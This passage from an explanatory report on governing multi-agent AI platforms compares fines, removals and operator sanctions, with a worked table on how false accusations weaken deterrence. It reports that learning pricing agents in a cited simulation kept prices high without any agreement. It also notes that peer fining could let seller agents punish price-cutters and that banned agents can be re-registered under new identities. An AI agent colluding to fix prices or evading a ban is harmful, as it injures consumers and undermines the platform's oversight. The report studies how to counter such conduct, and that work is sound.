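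Suppose an agent gains 0.24 a round by breaking a rule, as a defector does in a group of five at a synergy factor of 3.8. If it breaks the rule, it pays the fine with probability p. If it complies, it may still pay the fine because of an error or a false report, with probability q. Complying is then the better choice only if the fine exceeds

0.24 / (p − q).

| Violators who pay (p) | Compliant agents who pay (q) | Fine needed | What a compliant agent loses per round at that fine |
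|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 40% | 2.40 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 50% | no fine is enough | – |

In the third row, a heavy fine can still deter violations, but it takes from each compliant agent about a third of the 2.8 it gains when everyone contributes. An agent that can leave the platform may well do so. In the last row, no fine, however large, gives agents a reason to comply. Immediate removal on the marketing and chatbot platforms came close to this case.

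Small errors also add up when removal is permanent. If a platform wrongly removes 5 per cent of its compliant agents in each round, fewer than half of them remain after 15 rounds. Temporary suspension would do less damage at the same error rate. But to give agents a better reason to comply, the platform has to reduce the number of false accusations that succeed, as checks and reputation did in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

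### Sanctions from a central authority

A platform's operator could also punish agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adapts methods that governments use against price-fixing and rigged bids. An operator could lower an agent's score, take away some of its tools or its means of communication, or exclude it in stages. The agent would first lose access to valuable dealings, then be suspended for a fixed period, and finally be banned permanently. Penalties would grow with repeated violations or stronger evidence.

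The main advantage of enforcement by an operator is that no agent has to volunteer to pay for it. The operator can charge every agent a fee as a condition of entry, so an agent that wants to stay cannot leave the cost to others. On the lattice, plain cooperators could leave that cost to pool punishers. Honest agents in Ng and Shen's market also did much better with a regulator than when they had to fine each other.

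Automatic penalties can also reduce collusion among learning agents. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation by Chica and colleagues in which competing platforms learned to keep prices high without any agreement. The collusion fell almost to zero as the researchers raised a penalty for charging more than the market average. The program could read prices directly, so no one had to accuse anyone, but most norms are harder to measure than prices.

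Peer punishment also calls for caution because it could help sellers fix prices. Price-fixing is a form of cooperation that benefits the members of a group and harms everyone else, and Idowu and colleagues note that it lasts only if the members can detect and punish cheating. If a platform lets sellers fine each other at will, they could fine any seller that lowers its price.

Idowu and colleagues suggest countering such groups with leniency, under which the first agent to report a secret arrangement escapes punishment. This gives each member a reason to report before the others do. But it also rewards accusations, so the platform would need to check the evidence as carefully as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

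Central sanctions also have limits. It can be very difficult to show which agent, or which part of its training, produced a harmful result, and severe penalties may also discourage useful cooperation. The most important limit on open platforms is identity, because an owner can copy a banned agent, change it slightly and register it again. If that were easy, Ye and Steinhardt's rules would be much less effective, because a new account starts with enough influence to trigger a check.

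Requiring a deposit would make new identities more expensive, but it would also keep out some honest newcomers. ERC-8004 provides for independent checks of an agent's work, some backed by deposits, but Xiong and colleagues found no sign that anyone was running this part of the standard on the three blockchains by May 2026.

An operator can also abuse its power or make bad rules. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that groups of agents need sanctions that are legitimate, proportionate, reversible and understandable to the agents, but not necessarily more punishment. Reversible penalties at least let a platform restore an agent that it removed by mistake. The paper proposes testing models together with the institutions that govern them, while varying who enforces the rules and how an agent can make amends.
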